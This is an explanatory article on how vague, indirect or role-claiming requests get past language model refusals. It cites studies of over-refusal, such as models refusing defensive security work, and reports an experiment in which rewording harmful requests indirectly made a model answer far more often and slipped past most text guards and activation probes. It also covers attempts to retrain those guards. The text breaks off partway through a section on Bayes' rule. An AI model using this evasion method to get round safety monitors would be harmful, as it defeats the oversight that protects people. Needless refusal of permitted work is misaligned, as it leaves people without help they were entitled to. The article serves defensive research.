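# Vague requests, omitted details and claimed professions as ways around language model refusals

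## How models decide to refuse, and what a request can leave unsaid

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a request, and the companies that build these models train them to refuse some requests. Researchers have catalogued many technical tricks for getting past refusals, but a user can sometimes get past one in ordinary conversation by hinting at an aim, leaving out a telling detail, or claiming a profession that would justify the question. Honest people do all of this too, so a model that treats any short or indirect question as a sign of malice will turn many of them away. If it instead assumes that every such question is innocent, it will sometimes help someone who intends harm.

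### How a model learns to refuse

Models learn to refuse late in training. They first learn to predict text from a very large collection of writing, and developers then train them on how to behave. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers, some of which are refusals. In preference training, people or other models compare several answers to the same request, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that *RISA* (2026) places in the history of safety training, used both methods. In a later variant, the model imitates written reasoning that justifies each decision to refuse or comply.

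Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tried all three approaches on three small open models and found that the method, as well as the data, changed how refusal comes about inside the model. They wanted refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, does not reduce general ability, and responds to small targeted corrections, but no method achieved all three.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that under OpenAI's older policy on illicit behaviour, the model was supposed to refuse outright if a prompt sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or came too close to seeking them. Otherwise it was supposed to answer in full. The decision therefore depended on the intent the prompt seemed to express. The paper illustrates the weakness with two prompts that ask for exactly the same technical information.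 OpenAI's o3 model, which had learned to refuse in this way, answered the prompt written in dry engineering language and refused the one whose phrasing hinted a little more at misuse, though the information would have been equally dangerous both times. OpenAI trained the later GPT-5 to give safe completions instead, which help as far as possible while withholding what would enable harm.

Studies use different rules for counting refusals. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) counts a reply that offers only a safe alternative as a refusal, but not a clarifying question, a partial answer or a warning followed by an answer. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) also counts "degraded assistance", which is generic guidance that avoids actionable detail. A generic answer can therefore be a refusal in one study and not in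 the other, so refusal rates from different papers are hard to compare directly.

### Monitors, recall and false positives

Refusal training does not catch everything. In its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI acknowledged that model behaviour alone cannot deal with every risk. Developers therefore add monitors, which are systems separate from the model's refusal training that flag requests as unsafe.

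A text guard is a monitor that reads the text of a request. It is usually a language model that developers have fine-tuned to label requests safe or unsafe. An activation probe instead reads the protected model's internal activity. Each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as it processes a request. A simple probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds the results to get a single score. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, trained two probes on 3,000 labelled prompts. One used only the activations at the last token of the request (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the other learned which tokens to weigh most heavily.

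A user may not be able to tell what stopped a request. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety test for models that handle images as well as text, separates system-level refusals, where the surrounding system returns an error or nothing, from model-level refusals, where the model writes that it declines. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, logged blocks by the providers' classifiers separately because nothing the user says in the conversation can change them.

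Two numbers describe how well a monitor works:

- Recall is the share of harmful requests that the monitor flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags.

Most monitors produce a score and flag anything above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, so a recall figure means little without the corresponding false positive rate. Karne set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then compared recall at that setting.

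A monitor with a 1% false positive rate can still flag more harmless requests than harmful ones, because harmless requests are far more common. Suppose a service receives a million requests in a day and a thousand of them are harmful. If the monitor has 90% recall, it would flag 900 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged requests would be harmful.

Recall also gives a monitor equal credit for every harmful request it catches, including those the model would have refused anyway. If a model refuses 90 out of 100 harmful requests unaided, a monitor could catch exactly those 90 and score 90% recall without stopping any request that the model would have answered. Karne's study starts from this limitation.

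### Over-refusal

Over-refusal is refusing a request that deserved an answer. The standard example is a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning stop a program. XSTest is a widely used test made up of harmless questions like this one that contain an alarming word. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) defines the over-refusal rate as the share of safe prompts that a model refuses fully or partly. The defences it tested had higher rates on XSTest than on ordinary questions from real users.

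The best evidence from people at work comes from Campbell and colleagues, who collected 2,390 prompts from a US college competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. They put the prompts to three models from 2024. Every prompt came from a defender, and the models refused 12.2% of them. The refusal rate was 30.5% for prompts containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% for the rest, but these terms alone don't explain the refusals. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse. A classifier given only whether a prompt contained offensive security terms or a claim of authorisation scored 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One given a numerical summary of the prompt's whole meaning scored 0.83. The models seem to have learned a broad category of requests that resemble harmful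 ones, which includes defensive security work.

Some of this may have improved since. When Jordan ran the classic over-refusal tests on six production models in August 2026, the scores were close to the maximum. But those tests use harmless questions that only look dangerous. A student who asks how a piece of malware keeps itself running is asking for knowledge that an attacker could also use, and greater skill with vocabulary doesn't change that.

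Making a model refuse more can also make it refuse harmless requests. *RISA* cites earlier work in which a small amount of safety data improved a model, while too much made it refuse safe prompts. Across models, *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.84 between how safe models are on harmful prompts and how often they refuse harmless borderline ones, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. Much of the difference between "safe" and "unsafe" models may therefore be how readily they refuse anything doubtful, rather than how well they tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Both kinds of error also involve prompts near the decision boundary. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures*, an intervention made models refuse more. The harmful prompts that still got through lay closer to the boundary than the ones it corrected, and the harmless prompts it wrongly blocked were also close to the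 boundary.

### Dual-use requests

Many requests near that boundary are dual-use, meaning that the answer can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. *Blind Refusal* (2026) offers a useful test: knowledge is dangerous in this way if someone could take it from a helpful answer and use it to cause harm in a completely different context. Its categories include methods of defeating locks that could also be used to commit crimes.

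A person might ask a model how to open a filing cabinet whose key is missing. An answer that teaches a general technique for opening the lock is dual-use, since the technique would also work on other people's cabinets, but advice to ask the office manager for the spare key is not. The example is convenient because the stakes are low and most people would say the model should simply help, so one can change the request a little at a time and see what difference each change makes.

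### Five properties of a request

Discussions of evasion often lump together everything that makes a request "vague". At least five different things are involved.

| Property | Definition | In the cabinet request |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitness | How directly the wording states the aim of a request, whatever is being asked for | The user says outright that they want the drawer open, or only mentions that the key is gone |
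| Specificity | How much detail a request gives about the task, such as the target, tools or setting | The user names the make and model of the cabinet, or does not |
| Ambiguity | The property of a request that fits both a benign and a harmful purpose | The wording leaves open whose cabinet it is |
| Omission | Leaving out a fact that would change whether the request should be answered | The user knows that the cabinet belongs to a colleague and keeps quiet about it |
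| Role claim | A user's unverified statement of profession, ownership or permission | The user says that they are a locksmith |

The definition of explicitness follows Karne, who had each harmful request written at three levels. The least explicit leaves the reader to infer the aim, and the most explicit states it with nothing softened. Human annotators confirmed that the intent stayed constant and that the indirect version was the softest, but they were less consistent in telling the plain version from the blunt one. Karne found that explicitness alone has a large effect on whether a model answers. "Aim" here means the immediate result the user wants, not the reason for wanting it. The aim of the cabinet request is an open drawer, and a user can ask bluntly how to open the cabinet without giving a reason.

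Specificity concerns the task, but in everyday requests it tends to vary with other things, since a person with a worked-out plan, good or bad, usually has more details to give. If the malicious prompts in a test are also the most detailed, a model that refuses them may be reacting to the detail. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) was designed to avoid this problem. It has a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of each of 115 tasks, and keeps the harm domain, kind of help, complexity and specificity the same across the three. Annotators judged that every set stayed on one topic and that nearly all the prompts had the intended purpose. So a request's purpose can change without its level of detail changing.

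Some requests are more ambiguous than others. One can imagine a harmful purpose for almost any request, even a question about when a shop closes, which could help a thief. A definition of ambiguity that covered all of these requests would be useless. Uppaal and colleagues used a workable standard, keeping a prompt in the dual-use group only if one could coherently describe both a plausible benign use and a plausible misuse.

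Ambiguity and dual use usually occur together, but a request is ambiguous when the user's purpose is unclear, while an answer is dual-use when it can serve both harmless and harmful purposes. For example, a user might ask how to open a locked filing cabinet without giving a reason. If they add that they want to read a colleague's personnel file, the request is no longer ambiguous, but the technique for opening the lock is still dual-use.

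The text of a request cannot show whether something has been omitted. The owner of the cabinet and the nosy colleague can send exactly the same sentence, though only the colleague has hidden a fact that counts against the request. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) makes the general point that identical text cannot by itself reveal a difference in hidden intent. One can identify an omission by adding the missing fact and asking whether the right response would change. Leaving out that the cabinet belongs to somebody else is an omission by this test, while leaving out that it is grey only makes the request slightly less specific.

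Unlike an omission, which withholds a true detail, a role claim adds a detail to the request. The claim may be true or false, but nothing in the prompt can confirm it. "I'm a locksmith" is a role claim, and so is "It's my own cabinet". A request can also combine a role claim with an omission, as when a real locksmith states their profession but doesn't mention that they lack the owner's permission.

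These properties do not always occur together. A user can give the maker, the lock number and the contents of their toolbox without saying who owns the cabinet. That request is highly specific but still ambiguous. Another user asks for help getting into a colleague's things without her noticing. This request mentions no cabinet, lock or tool, so it is very vague, but it is plainly harmful. A request can also be clear without being explicit. Someone might complain about a colleague, mention that her drawer holds the letters he wants to read in secret, and add that the key is missing. He has asked for nothing directly, but few readers would wonder what he wants.

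More detail can reduce ambiguity if it bears on what is unclear. A cabinet's lock number doesn't indicate who owns it. If the user adds that the cabinet came with the flat and that the previous tenant has sent a note about it, that is a role claim, which helps establish ownership if it is true.

Other well-known ways around refusals work differently from leaving out details. Encoded text puts the request into a cipher or an odd format, but anyone who decodes it can see the full aim. Fictional framing also includes the aim, but assigns it to a character in a story or role-play. Instructions hidden in documents, known as prompt injection, come from a third party whose text the model processes. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI's latest guidance lists such manipulation separately from harmful instructions by users. Splitting a task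 into innocent-looking pieces, which appears in records of real misuse, is more similar to leaving out details, because each piece omits what the others are for.

### Three awkward users

An honest person might type only "open filing cabinet without key". The request is explicit about its aim, low in specificity and ambiguous. It is less obvious whether it involves an omission. The user hasn't said that the cabinet is theirs, and if a cautious model would refuse the bare request but answer the owner, then strictly by the definition the owner has omitted something. That seems right, even if it sounds harsh, because calling something an omission doesn't accuse the user of anything. Most people who leave out a relevant fact are in a hurry or haven't realized it is relevant.

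People whom a model has misread in this way tend to say they would rather have been asked what they meant. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in conversations about mental health, both users and mental health professionals wanted the model to ask this before refusing. The professionals compared it with clinical practice, where a therapist tries to find out the need behind a request. This is evidence of what people want, but it doesn't settle whether a dishonest user would simply answer the question with a lie.

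Users may also omit details because they are confidential. A lawyer who needs to open a cabinet for a client may have a duty not to reveal who the client is or what is inside. The lawyer deliberately leaves these facts out, knowing they would settle the matter, but this is not dishonest. If the lawyer mentions the profession, the claim is true but the model cannot check it. If the lawyer doesn't, the request looks the same as the nosy colleague's. So even when one can tell that a user is withholding something on purpose, the purpose is not necessarily bad.

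The third user asks about the cabinet out of curiosity, with no harmful aim, and remembers the answer a month later during a quarrel at work. When they asked, they hid no fact and made no false claim, and they would have given a sincere and harmless reply to a question about their purpose. Of the five properties, only ambiguity still fits, because it depends on which purposes the text is compatible with, not on what the user has in mind. There is no deception for a defence to detect, so only the content of the answer or some later event could make a difference.

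### What vagueness costs the asker

Vague wording can help people get past refusals, but it has a drawback, which is why not everyone with bad intentions uses it all the time. The drawback differs depending on which property of the request is vague.

The clearest measurements of what requests leave out come from harmless questions. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied deep research agents, which search the web in many steps and write a long report with citations. Three junior researchers used such an agent for two weeks, and Wen and colleagues compared the first version of each question with the final one. In 176 of 203 pairs, the final version contained information that the first had lacked. Of these 176 first versions, 45% lacked scope, such as a period, place or population, 37% lacked technical terms, and 33% lacked preferences about the answer, with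 some overlap. Often the researchers could not have done better at the start, because people looking for information may not know precisely what they need or may lack the expert's word for it.

Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing tests and gave both versions to three agents. For a complete question q and a stripped version q′, they measured

Δ = average of [ S(answer to q′; q) − S(answer to q; q) ]

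where S is the score of an answer. Both answers face the requirements of the complete question, so Δ is negative when the agent fails to guess what the user left out. It was negative for most combinations of agent and test. Losing the scope or the technical terms did significant damage in most cases, losing the preferences did less, and losing everything did the most. The citations held up well throughout: the sources still supported the claims. The agents wrote sound reports that answered a somewhat different question.

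The agents seldom asked for the missing details. Most often, an agent showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When it did notice, it usually stated an assumption and carried on. The search records suggest where the assumed details came from. When details were removed from the question, a smaller share of the words in the agents' searches came from the user, and a larger share appeared in neither the question nor the documents the agent had found. Wen and colleagues attribute these words to the model filling the gap with a typical case learned in training.

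Leaving out details can hinder or help someone trying to misuse a model. A question about "a filing cabinet" gets advice for filing cabinets in general, which may not work on the one in the asker's office. But if the model assumes the most common kind of lock, and the asker's cabinet has that lock, the asker gets specific instructions without having given the details. Research on harmless questions cannot show how often this happens with dangerous requests, though it does suggest that the model's guess will be worst when the user's situation is unusual.

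Lower explicitness works much better for the user because it removes nothing from the description of the task. In Karne's study, most of the softly worded requests that the model did not refuse still drew harmful answers. A user can name the exact cabinet model, and so get exact advice, while leaving the language model to infer that they want to open it.

Developers also want models to be good at such inferences for reasons unrelated to misuse. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, sets models the goal of understanding human intentions beyond specific instructions. Mowshowitz summarises the guidance for unclear questions as covering every reading where possible and seeking clarification where necessary. This is the right help for the owner who typed five words and has no key, but the colleague who typed the same five words gets it too. If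 the first answer is too general, either of them can add the number stamped on the lock, which makes the next answer more useful without revealing whose cabinet it is.

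## How indirect wording changes refusals and safety filters

In September 2026 Karne tested 647 harmful requests on Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, wording each one indirectly, directly and bluntly. The model answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

### One request in three wordings

The requests came from Aegis 2.0, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, three public collections of harmful prompts that researchers use to test safety. A language model rated each request on three levels of explicitness, kept the original wording for the level it matched, and wrote versions for the other two, with instructions to keep the goal and every concrete detail the same. Two models then checked each set. A set passed only if a full answer to any version would also satisfy the original request, and each version was clearly more explicit than the one below it.

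Only 14 of the 647 original requests were indirect, so a model could score well on these collections while hardly ever facing one.

Two annotators reviewed 100 of the sets and judged that all three versions made the same request in 97 and 100 of them, respectively. They picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88 and 83 sets, but reproduced the full order in only 38 and 33, mostly because they rated the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. Guessing would reproduce the full order in about 17. This matters little for the main result, because refusals differ mostly between the indirect version and the other two. The model refused 284 requests in both their direct and blunt versions but answered the indirect ones.

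Karne sent each version eight times and counted it as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help. This test is strict but fair, since a real user can also try again. He switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning and gave it no developer instructions, so a finished product built on the same model might behave differently. The indirect versions were the longest, but length probably doesn't explain the results, because the blunt versions were also longer than the direct ones and the model refused them more.

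The pattern held when Karne repeated the test on Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It answered more requests at every level: 482 indirect, 114 direct and 27 blunt.

### Is an indirect request simply milder?

A model may be right to answer a softer version of a request if that version asks for less. Karne examined 344 requests that the model refused all eight times when they were worded bluntly but answered in a softer version. He graded each answer against the original request, not the softened one. Two automatic graders both found at least one harmful answer for 297 of the 344 requests, or 86%. Two people then judged 200 of these answers without knowing that the model might have seen different wording. One found that all 198 answers they labelled fulfilled the original request in usable form, and the other found that 194 of 200 did.

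That answers the objection about the content of the answers, but not whether the model should have refused the request as worded. Suppose the original request is for a way into a colleague's filing cabinet without her knowledge, and the indirect version only hints at this. Karne's grading would count instructions for opening the lock as harmful because the grader knows about the colleague, but the model may have had much weaker evidence. Karne's checks reduce this problem, since a careful reader was supposed to recognise the same request at every level. But two requests can ask for the same thing while giving different amounts of evidence about why the user wants it.

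This problem is clearest at the blunt level, where the rewriting model could state that the act was illegal, whom it would hurt, or that the user wanted to get away with it. Refusing such requests more readily is partly a sensible response to that evidence, though not every model responds this way. *DeflectBench* (2026), which tested the much milder domain of misleading rhetoric, reports that openly stating manipulative intent raised refusals in two of four models and made little difference to the other two.

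Comparing the direct and indirect levels avoids the added statements of malice, but the indirect versions could use a hypothetical, a third party or a harmless-sounding pretext. Karne did not separate these from plain indirectness, so some of the effect may come from fictional framing or from something close to a role claim. The fall from 340 answers to 71 is strong evidence that wording matters, but it is only an upper estimate of the effect of explicitness alone.

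The harm grading still matters because a model can stop refusing without giving a harmful answer. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) replaced the words most likely to trigger refusal in harmful prompts for five Qwen3.5 models. Refusal rates fell by 8 to 20 percentage points, but the share of harmful replies changed by less than 3 points in every model. Counting refusals alone would have greatly overstated the danger. Karne's rewrites changed the whole request rather than single words, which may be why so many of the resulting answers were harmful.

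Poor understanding of indirect requests was probably not the main reason the model answered them in Karne's study, because the answers usually delivered what the original request had asked for. It might still contribute, and there is some evidence from harmless tasks that indirect wording makes requests harder to understand. *Lost in the Request* (2026) tested email assistants and found that indirect phrasing lowered performance in all six combinations of model and system, and significantly in five.

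### The filters miss the same requests

A filter in front of the model would be most useful on these requests. Karne tested seven monitors, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Four were text guards, two were activation probes, and one was Latent Guard, from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Latent Guard checks whether the model's activations are closer to their average for harmful or for harmless examples.

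| Monitor | Indirect requests flagged | Blunt requests flagged | Recall on indirect requests the model refused | Recall on indirect requests the model answered | Flipped requests missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (text) | 15% | 94% | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard (text) | 40% | 99% | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard (text) | 54% | 99% | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (text) | 59% | 76% | 63% | 55% | 153 |
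| Linear probe (internal) | 43% | 94% | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe (internal) | 45% | 99% | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard (internal) | 44% | 87% | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Every monitor flagged more requests as the wording grew blunter, while the model answered fewer. An ordinary recall figure can therefore be misleading. Llama Guard 3 caught 94% of the blunt requests, but the model refused nearly all of those unaided. Llama Guard 3 missed 321 of the 344 requests that the model refused when they were blunt but answered when they were worded indirectly.

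The monitors could distinguish harmful from harmless text to some extent. WildGuard scored a randomly chosen harmful indirect request above a randomly chosen harmless prompt 96% of the time, and Llama Guard 3 did so 70% of the time. But many indirect requests scored below the high threshold needed to keep the false positive rate at 1%. With the threshold lowered to allow a 10% false positive rate, WildGuard missed only 39 flipped requests, though the four text guards still missed more than a third of them on average.

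The requests the model answers may be milder, in which case the guards could reasonably pass them. Karne checked this by splitting the requests into eight categories of harm. In every category, the four text guards taken together had higher recall on refused requests than on answered ones. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because severity can still vary within a category such as fraud.

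Developers often run several monitors together so that one can catch what another misses, but this helped very little here. When a flag from either of two monitors was enough, the best pair missed 108 flipped requests instead of 153, but it also flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. When Karne allowed gpt-oss-safeguard that same rate, it missed only 116 on its own. With thresholds strict enough to keep the combined share of harmless prompts flagged at 1%, no pair beat gpt-oss-safeguard alone, and all seven monitors together missed 184 requests. Averaging two monitors' scores beat the best single monitor for only one of the 21 pairs, which missed 133.

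Combining monitors works well when their mistakes are unrelated. But in 15 of the 21 pairs of monitors, both missed the same requests more often than would be expected by chance.

### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

Internal monitors might do better than this, because a model could internally represent a request as harmful and still fail to refuse it, and a probe could detect that representation. Zhao and colleagues found evidence that models do sometimes represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

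They used a simple method to look for a concept inside a model. Average the activations for harmful requests, then subtract the average for harmless ones:

v = mean(h for harmful requests) − mean(h for harmless requests)

Here h is the list of activations at a chosen token and layer. The difference v is a direction, and researchers can measure how far along it the activations for any new request lie. In steering, they add v to the activations while the model runs and see what changes.

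A chat system adds a few fixed tokens after the user's last word, before the model replies. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a research summary on the forum LessWrong, compares the model's activations at the last token of the user's text with those at the last added token. For harmful requests that the model answered, activations at the earlier token resembled those for harmful requests it refused, while activations at the later token resembled those for harmless requests it answered. The activations seem to carry harmfulness at the earlier token and the decision to refuse at the later one.

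To test whether these directions have different effects, the researchers asked the model whether a request could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a harmless request, the model answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction left it at "No". The second result is weaker evidence because refusals also begin with words like "No". In Zhao and colleagues' conference slides, steering along the refusal direction also gave "No" for a request about making a bomb, which is the wrong answer. This fits their view that the refusal direction mostly produces refusing words and does not change the model's judgment of harm.

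According to the slides, the two directions have a similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. *HARC* (2026) found separate directions in five model families, though they were clearly separate only in certain layers.

Indirect wording lowered the harm reading as well as the refusal reading in Karne's tests. If it had affected only the refusal direction, Latent Guard should have caught most of his requests. Karne measured the harm reading in standard deviations of the readings for ordinary harmless prompts, with the 1% threshold at 2.1. The indirect requests that the model refused averaged 3.1, and those it answered averaged 1.2. For the 284 requests that the model answered only in indirect form, the harm reading fell by an average of 2.4 between the direct and indirect versions, and the refusal reading fell by 5.0.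 So the model's measured recognition of harm had weakened, rather than the model clearly recognising these requests as harmful and failing to act.

Zhao and colleagues had a more hopeful result for Latent Guard, which was right on 75% of persuasive prompts for the model Qwen2, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Karne used his own version of Latent Guard on another model, with a strict limit on false positives. Still, Latent Guard also did better in his study, flagging 44% of all indirect requests, against 15% for Llama Guard 3. That advantage came mostly from requests that the model would have refused.

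Changing a request's grammar seems to have a different effect from softening its vocabulary. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) put 100 harmful requests to 16 open models in eight grammatical forms. The original requests were all commands, and the other versions changed the mood, tense or voice but kept the meaning. They gave each model ten attempts at a request. With the form that worked best against each model, the share of requests that drew a harmful answer was 15 to 71 percentage points higher than with commands. Larger models were not reliably safer, and in three of the eight model families the increase was greater for the larger model.

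Yet the internal sign of harm hardly changed. A simple classifier that Klerings and colleagues trained on the activations for commands was about 70% accurate on commands and on every other form. This may be because changing a sentence's grammar leaves its alarming words in place, while Karne's rewriting removed many of them. A classifier with 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, could also miss the kind of gradual fall that Karne measured.

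### Explicitness as a learned shortcut

These results fit shortcut learning, in which a system learns a feature that usually goes with the right answer in its training data, then relies on that feature even when it no longer predicts the answer. If the harmful examples are mostly blunt commands, a model can perform well in training by treating bluntness or command phrasing as part of what makes a request harmful.

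Karne tested this in Qwen3Guard by steering. For half of the requests he calculated the average change in the guard's activations from the indirect version to the blunt one:

e = mean[h(blunt) − h(indirect)]

He then added α·e to the activations of indirect requests from the other half that Gemma had answered, without changing their text. At α = 1, the added vector was as large as the average change from indirect to blunt wording. The guard flagged 26% of these requests without steering, 57% at α = 0.2, 91% at α = 0.5 and all of them at α = 1. Adding a vector of the same size in a random direction left the rate between 26% and 28%.

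Blunt versions may simply look more harmful to the guard, in which case e would only measure harmfulness. To test this, Karne removed the part of e that lay along the guard's harm direction, and a full push still raised the rate to 85%. He also calculated the direction from harmless requests written at the same three levels, and pushing along it raised the rate to 96%. The second test is more convincing because nothing in that text was harmful, while the first removed only one direction and information about harm can be spread over several. Both tests used a single guard and pushed only harmful requests, so they don't show how many harmless requests the same push would make the guard flag.

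Klerings and colleagues found that grammatical form has a similar effect inside Gemma-2 2B, a small open model. They identified a feature that is more active when a request is a command, then strengthened it in harmful requests that weren't phrased as commands and that the model had answered. The model then refused all of them, while strengthening random features produced refusals in only 18% of cases. Strengthening the command feature also made the model refuse roughly half to two-thirds of the harmless but alarming requests it had answered. Weakening the feature in harmful commands led to harmful answers in only 8% of cases. Command form therefore contributes to refusal but doesn't determine it alone, and signs of harm in the content can keep the model refusing.

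The training data are a likely cause. Klerings and colleagues found that in three open collections of training data, between 59% and 87% of user prompts ended in a command at every stage of training. To test whether this matters, they trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B from the untuned base model. When all the safety examples were commands, the resulting model answered no harmful commands but gave harmful answers to 85% of requests phrased in the way it handled worst.

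Varying the grammar of only the safety examples cut that 85% to 8%, but it raised harmful answers to plain commands from 0% to 23%. Klerings and colleagues suspect this rise happened because fewer safety examples were now commands, while the ordinary training examples were still mostly commands and taught the model to obey them.

### Retraining a guard on both kinds of request

Karne ran into the same difficulty when he retrained Qwen3Guard. He set aside 197 of the 647 requests for testing and trained the guard on the other 450, always with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. After each round of training, he reset the threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. In the table, recall on answered requests covers the 105 test requests that Gemma answered in their indirect form. The false positive columns cover indirectly worded harmless prompts and XSTest,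 the collection of harmless questions with alarming words. The last column averages recall over 24 other sets of harmful prompts not used in training.

| Training data | Recall on answered requests | False positives, indirect wording | False positives, XSTest | Recall on 24 other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful originals, ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
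| The same, plus over-refusal prompts | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% |
| Harmful requests at three levels, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus over-refusal prompts | 91% | about 2% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at three levels, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for drifting | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

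Training on the harmful requests in their original wording helped only moderately, because it gave the guard more harmful examples but hardly any indirect ones. Adding all three wordings of the same requests raised recall to 98% and caught every test request that had flipped.

That guard also flagged 16.1% of harmless prompts that were worded indirectly. Every deliberately indirect example in its training data was labeled unsafe, so it learned to treat indirectness itself as a warning sign. These false alarms would affect people who are polite or hesitant, and anyone who habitually asks in a roundabout way.

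Karne then rewrote 450 harmless prompts at the same three levels and used them in place of the ordinary harmless ones. Explicitness now varied in the same way across harmful and harmless prompts, so it no longer helped the guard tell them apart. False positives on indirect wording fell to 1.1%, and recall stayed at 89%. Lowering the untrained guard's threshold could not have achieved this, since that guard caught only 68% of the same requests even with a 10% false positive rate.

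The retrained guard wrongly flagged 9.4% of XSTest, compared with 0.4% before any training. The three wordings did not cause the increase, because training on the original requests alone raised the figure further, to 13.7%. The harmless training examples contained no alarming words, so the guard may have learned to treat such words as signs of harm.

Karne made the guard worse by also training it on harmless requests that look harmful, which is the natural fix. He used 1,350 of them from OR-Bench, a collection for measuring over-refusal. XSTest errors fell only from 9.4% to 8.3%, while average recall on the 24 other sets fell from 55% to 44%, the untrained guard's level. Recall on the persuasive prompts among them fell from 36% to under 4%. The same data did even more damage to the guard trained on original wording. Its recall on answered requests dropped from 42% to 4%, and it caught none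 of the persuasive prompts.

This seems to happen because OR-Bench prompts mention dangerous subjects indirectly and are labeled safe. Many persuasion attempts are written in a similar style, so the guard learned to stop treating that style as suspicious, whether or not the request was harmful. Over-refusal data can therefore teach a guard a new shortcut, treating indirect wording as a sign that a request is harmless.

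Karne's last version used a closer match. He took harmless requests with alarming words and rewrote these at three levels too, so that both the words and the degrees of explicitness appeared under the safe label. He also added a penalty for changing the guard's verdicts on harmless text. For each training example the quantity to minimise was

L = −log p(correct label) + w · Σₖ sₖ log(sₖ / tₖ)

where s and t are the probabilities that the new and old guards give to each possible verdict k, and w sets the strength of the penalty. The second term applied only to harmless examples and is zero when the two guards agree exactly. XSTest errors fell to 4.8%. Recall on persuasive prompts also fell, from 36% to 23%, so a developer would still have to choose which kind of mistake matters more.

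Llama Guard 3 went through the same stages with larger changes. With harmful requests rewritten at three levels, its recall on answered requests rose from 5% to 99%, but it also wrongly flagged 38% of indirect harmless prompts. Rewriting the harmless prompts too cut that to 1.3% and lowered recall to 90%. Alarming words remained a bigger problem than in Qwen3Guard, and even the last version wrongly flagged 13% of XSTest.

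These recall figures probably overstate how well the guards detect indirect requests. The same language model wrote the indirect requests for training and for testing, so a guard could do well partly by learning how that model hints at things. The 24 outside sets are a harder test, and there the gain from training on both kinds of request was 11 percentage points rather than 65. Karne retrained only the text guards, not the activation probes or Gemma itself, which would still answer whatever the guards let through.

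### How far the results extend

Karne's main numbers come from two open models and from single requests in English. His study did not cover long conversations, in which someone can spread hints over many turns. He also dropped 67 of his original 714 requests. The rewriting model had refused to reword 29 of these, mostly because they concerned biology, so the study provides the least evidence on some of the most dangerous subjects.

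The closest evidence for the large commercial models is an April 2026 test of 31 models from 11 companies, reported in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026). The models gave unsafe answers to 3.84% of harmful requests in their usual wording and to about 55% when the same aims appeared in an unfamiliar style. The requests were restyled far more heavily than Karne's and also gave the models a different task, so the result does not isolate the effect of indirect wording. It does show that a low failure rate on plainly worded requests is weak evidence about other wordings. Results also varied widely by company. Anthropic's models gave unsafe answers to 16.73% of the restyled requests, while the rate for several other companies' models was above 65%.

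## What a claimed profession or permission proves

Indirect wording leaves a model to infer what the user wants, while a role claim gives it a reason to help, such as that the user is a nurse, a security tester or the owner of the account they want to get into. The claim can still be evidence even though the model cannot check it. How strong that evidence is depends on how often honest people make the claim compared with dishonest people.

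### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule gives the probability of something after new evidence comes in. Suppose that each sender is either malicious (M) or honest (H), and that the evidence is a role claim (C). Then

P(M | C) = P(C | M) · P(M) / [ P(C | M) · P(M) + P(C | H) · P(H) ]

P(M) is the share of all senders who are malicious, and P(C | M) is the share of malicious senders who make the claim. The result, P(M | C), is the share of claimants who are malicious.

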